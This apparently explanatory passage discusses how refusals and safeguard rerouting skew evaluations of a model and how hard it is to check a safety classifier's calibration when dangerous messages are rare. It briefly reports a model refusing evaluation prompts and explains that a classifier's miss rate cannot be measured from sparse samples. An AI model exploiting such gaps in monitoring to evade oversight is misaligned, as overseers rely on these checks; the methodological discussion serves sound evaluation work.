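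*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. In other cases, the model refused prompts, or Anthropic's safeguards sent them to a weaker model. Calculating calibration from the remaining answers excludes the most sensitive questions, which may be the ones a safety evaluation is about, so reports should state how many items the model refused and how many another model answered.

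Calibration is hardest to check when dangerous messages are rare. Suppose a classifier gives 2,000 of a million messages a high score. Reviewers label a random 500 of these and find 300 dangerous ones, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 64%. That is enough to check the calibration of the high scores. The reviewers also label 1,000 of the other 998,000 messages and find nothing dangerous. The true rate among these messages could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 dangerous messages, which is more than the estimated 1,200 among the high-scoring ones.

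The evaluator can therefore report how trustworthy a high score is, but not how many dangerous cases the classifier misses. Adding test cases written to be dangerous would show which kinds of danger the classifier can detect, but not how often it misses them in real traffic. When there are too few dangerous cases, a report should give the counts with their intervals and make no claim about calibration at low scores.
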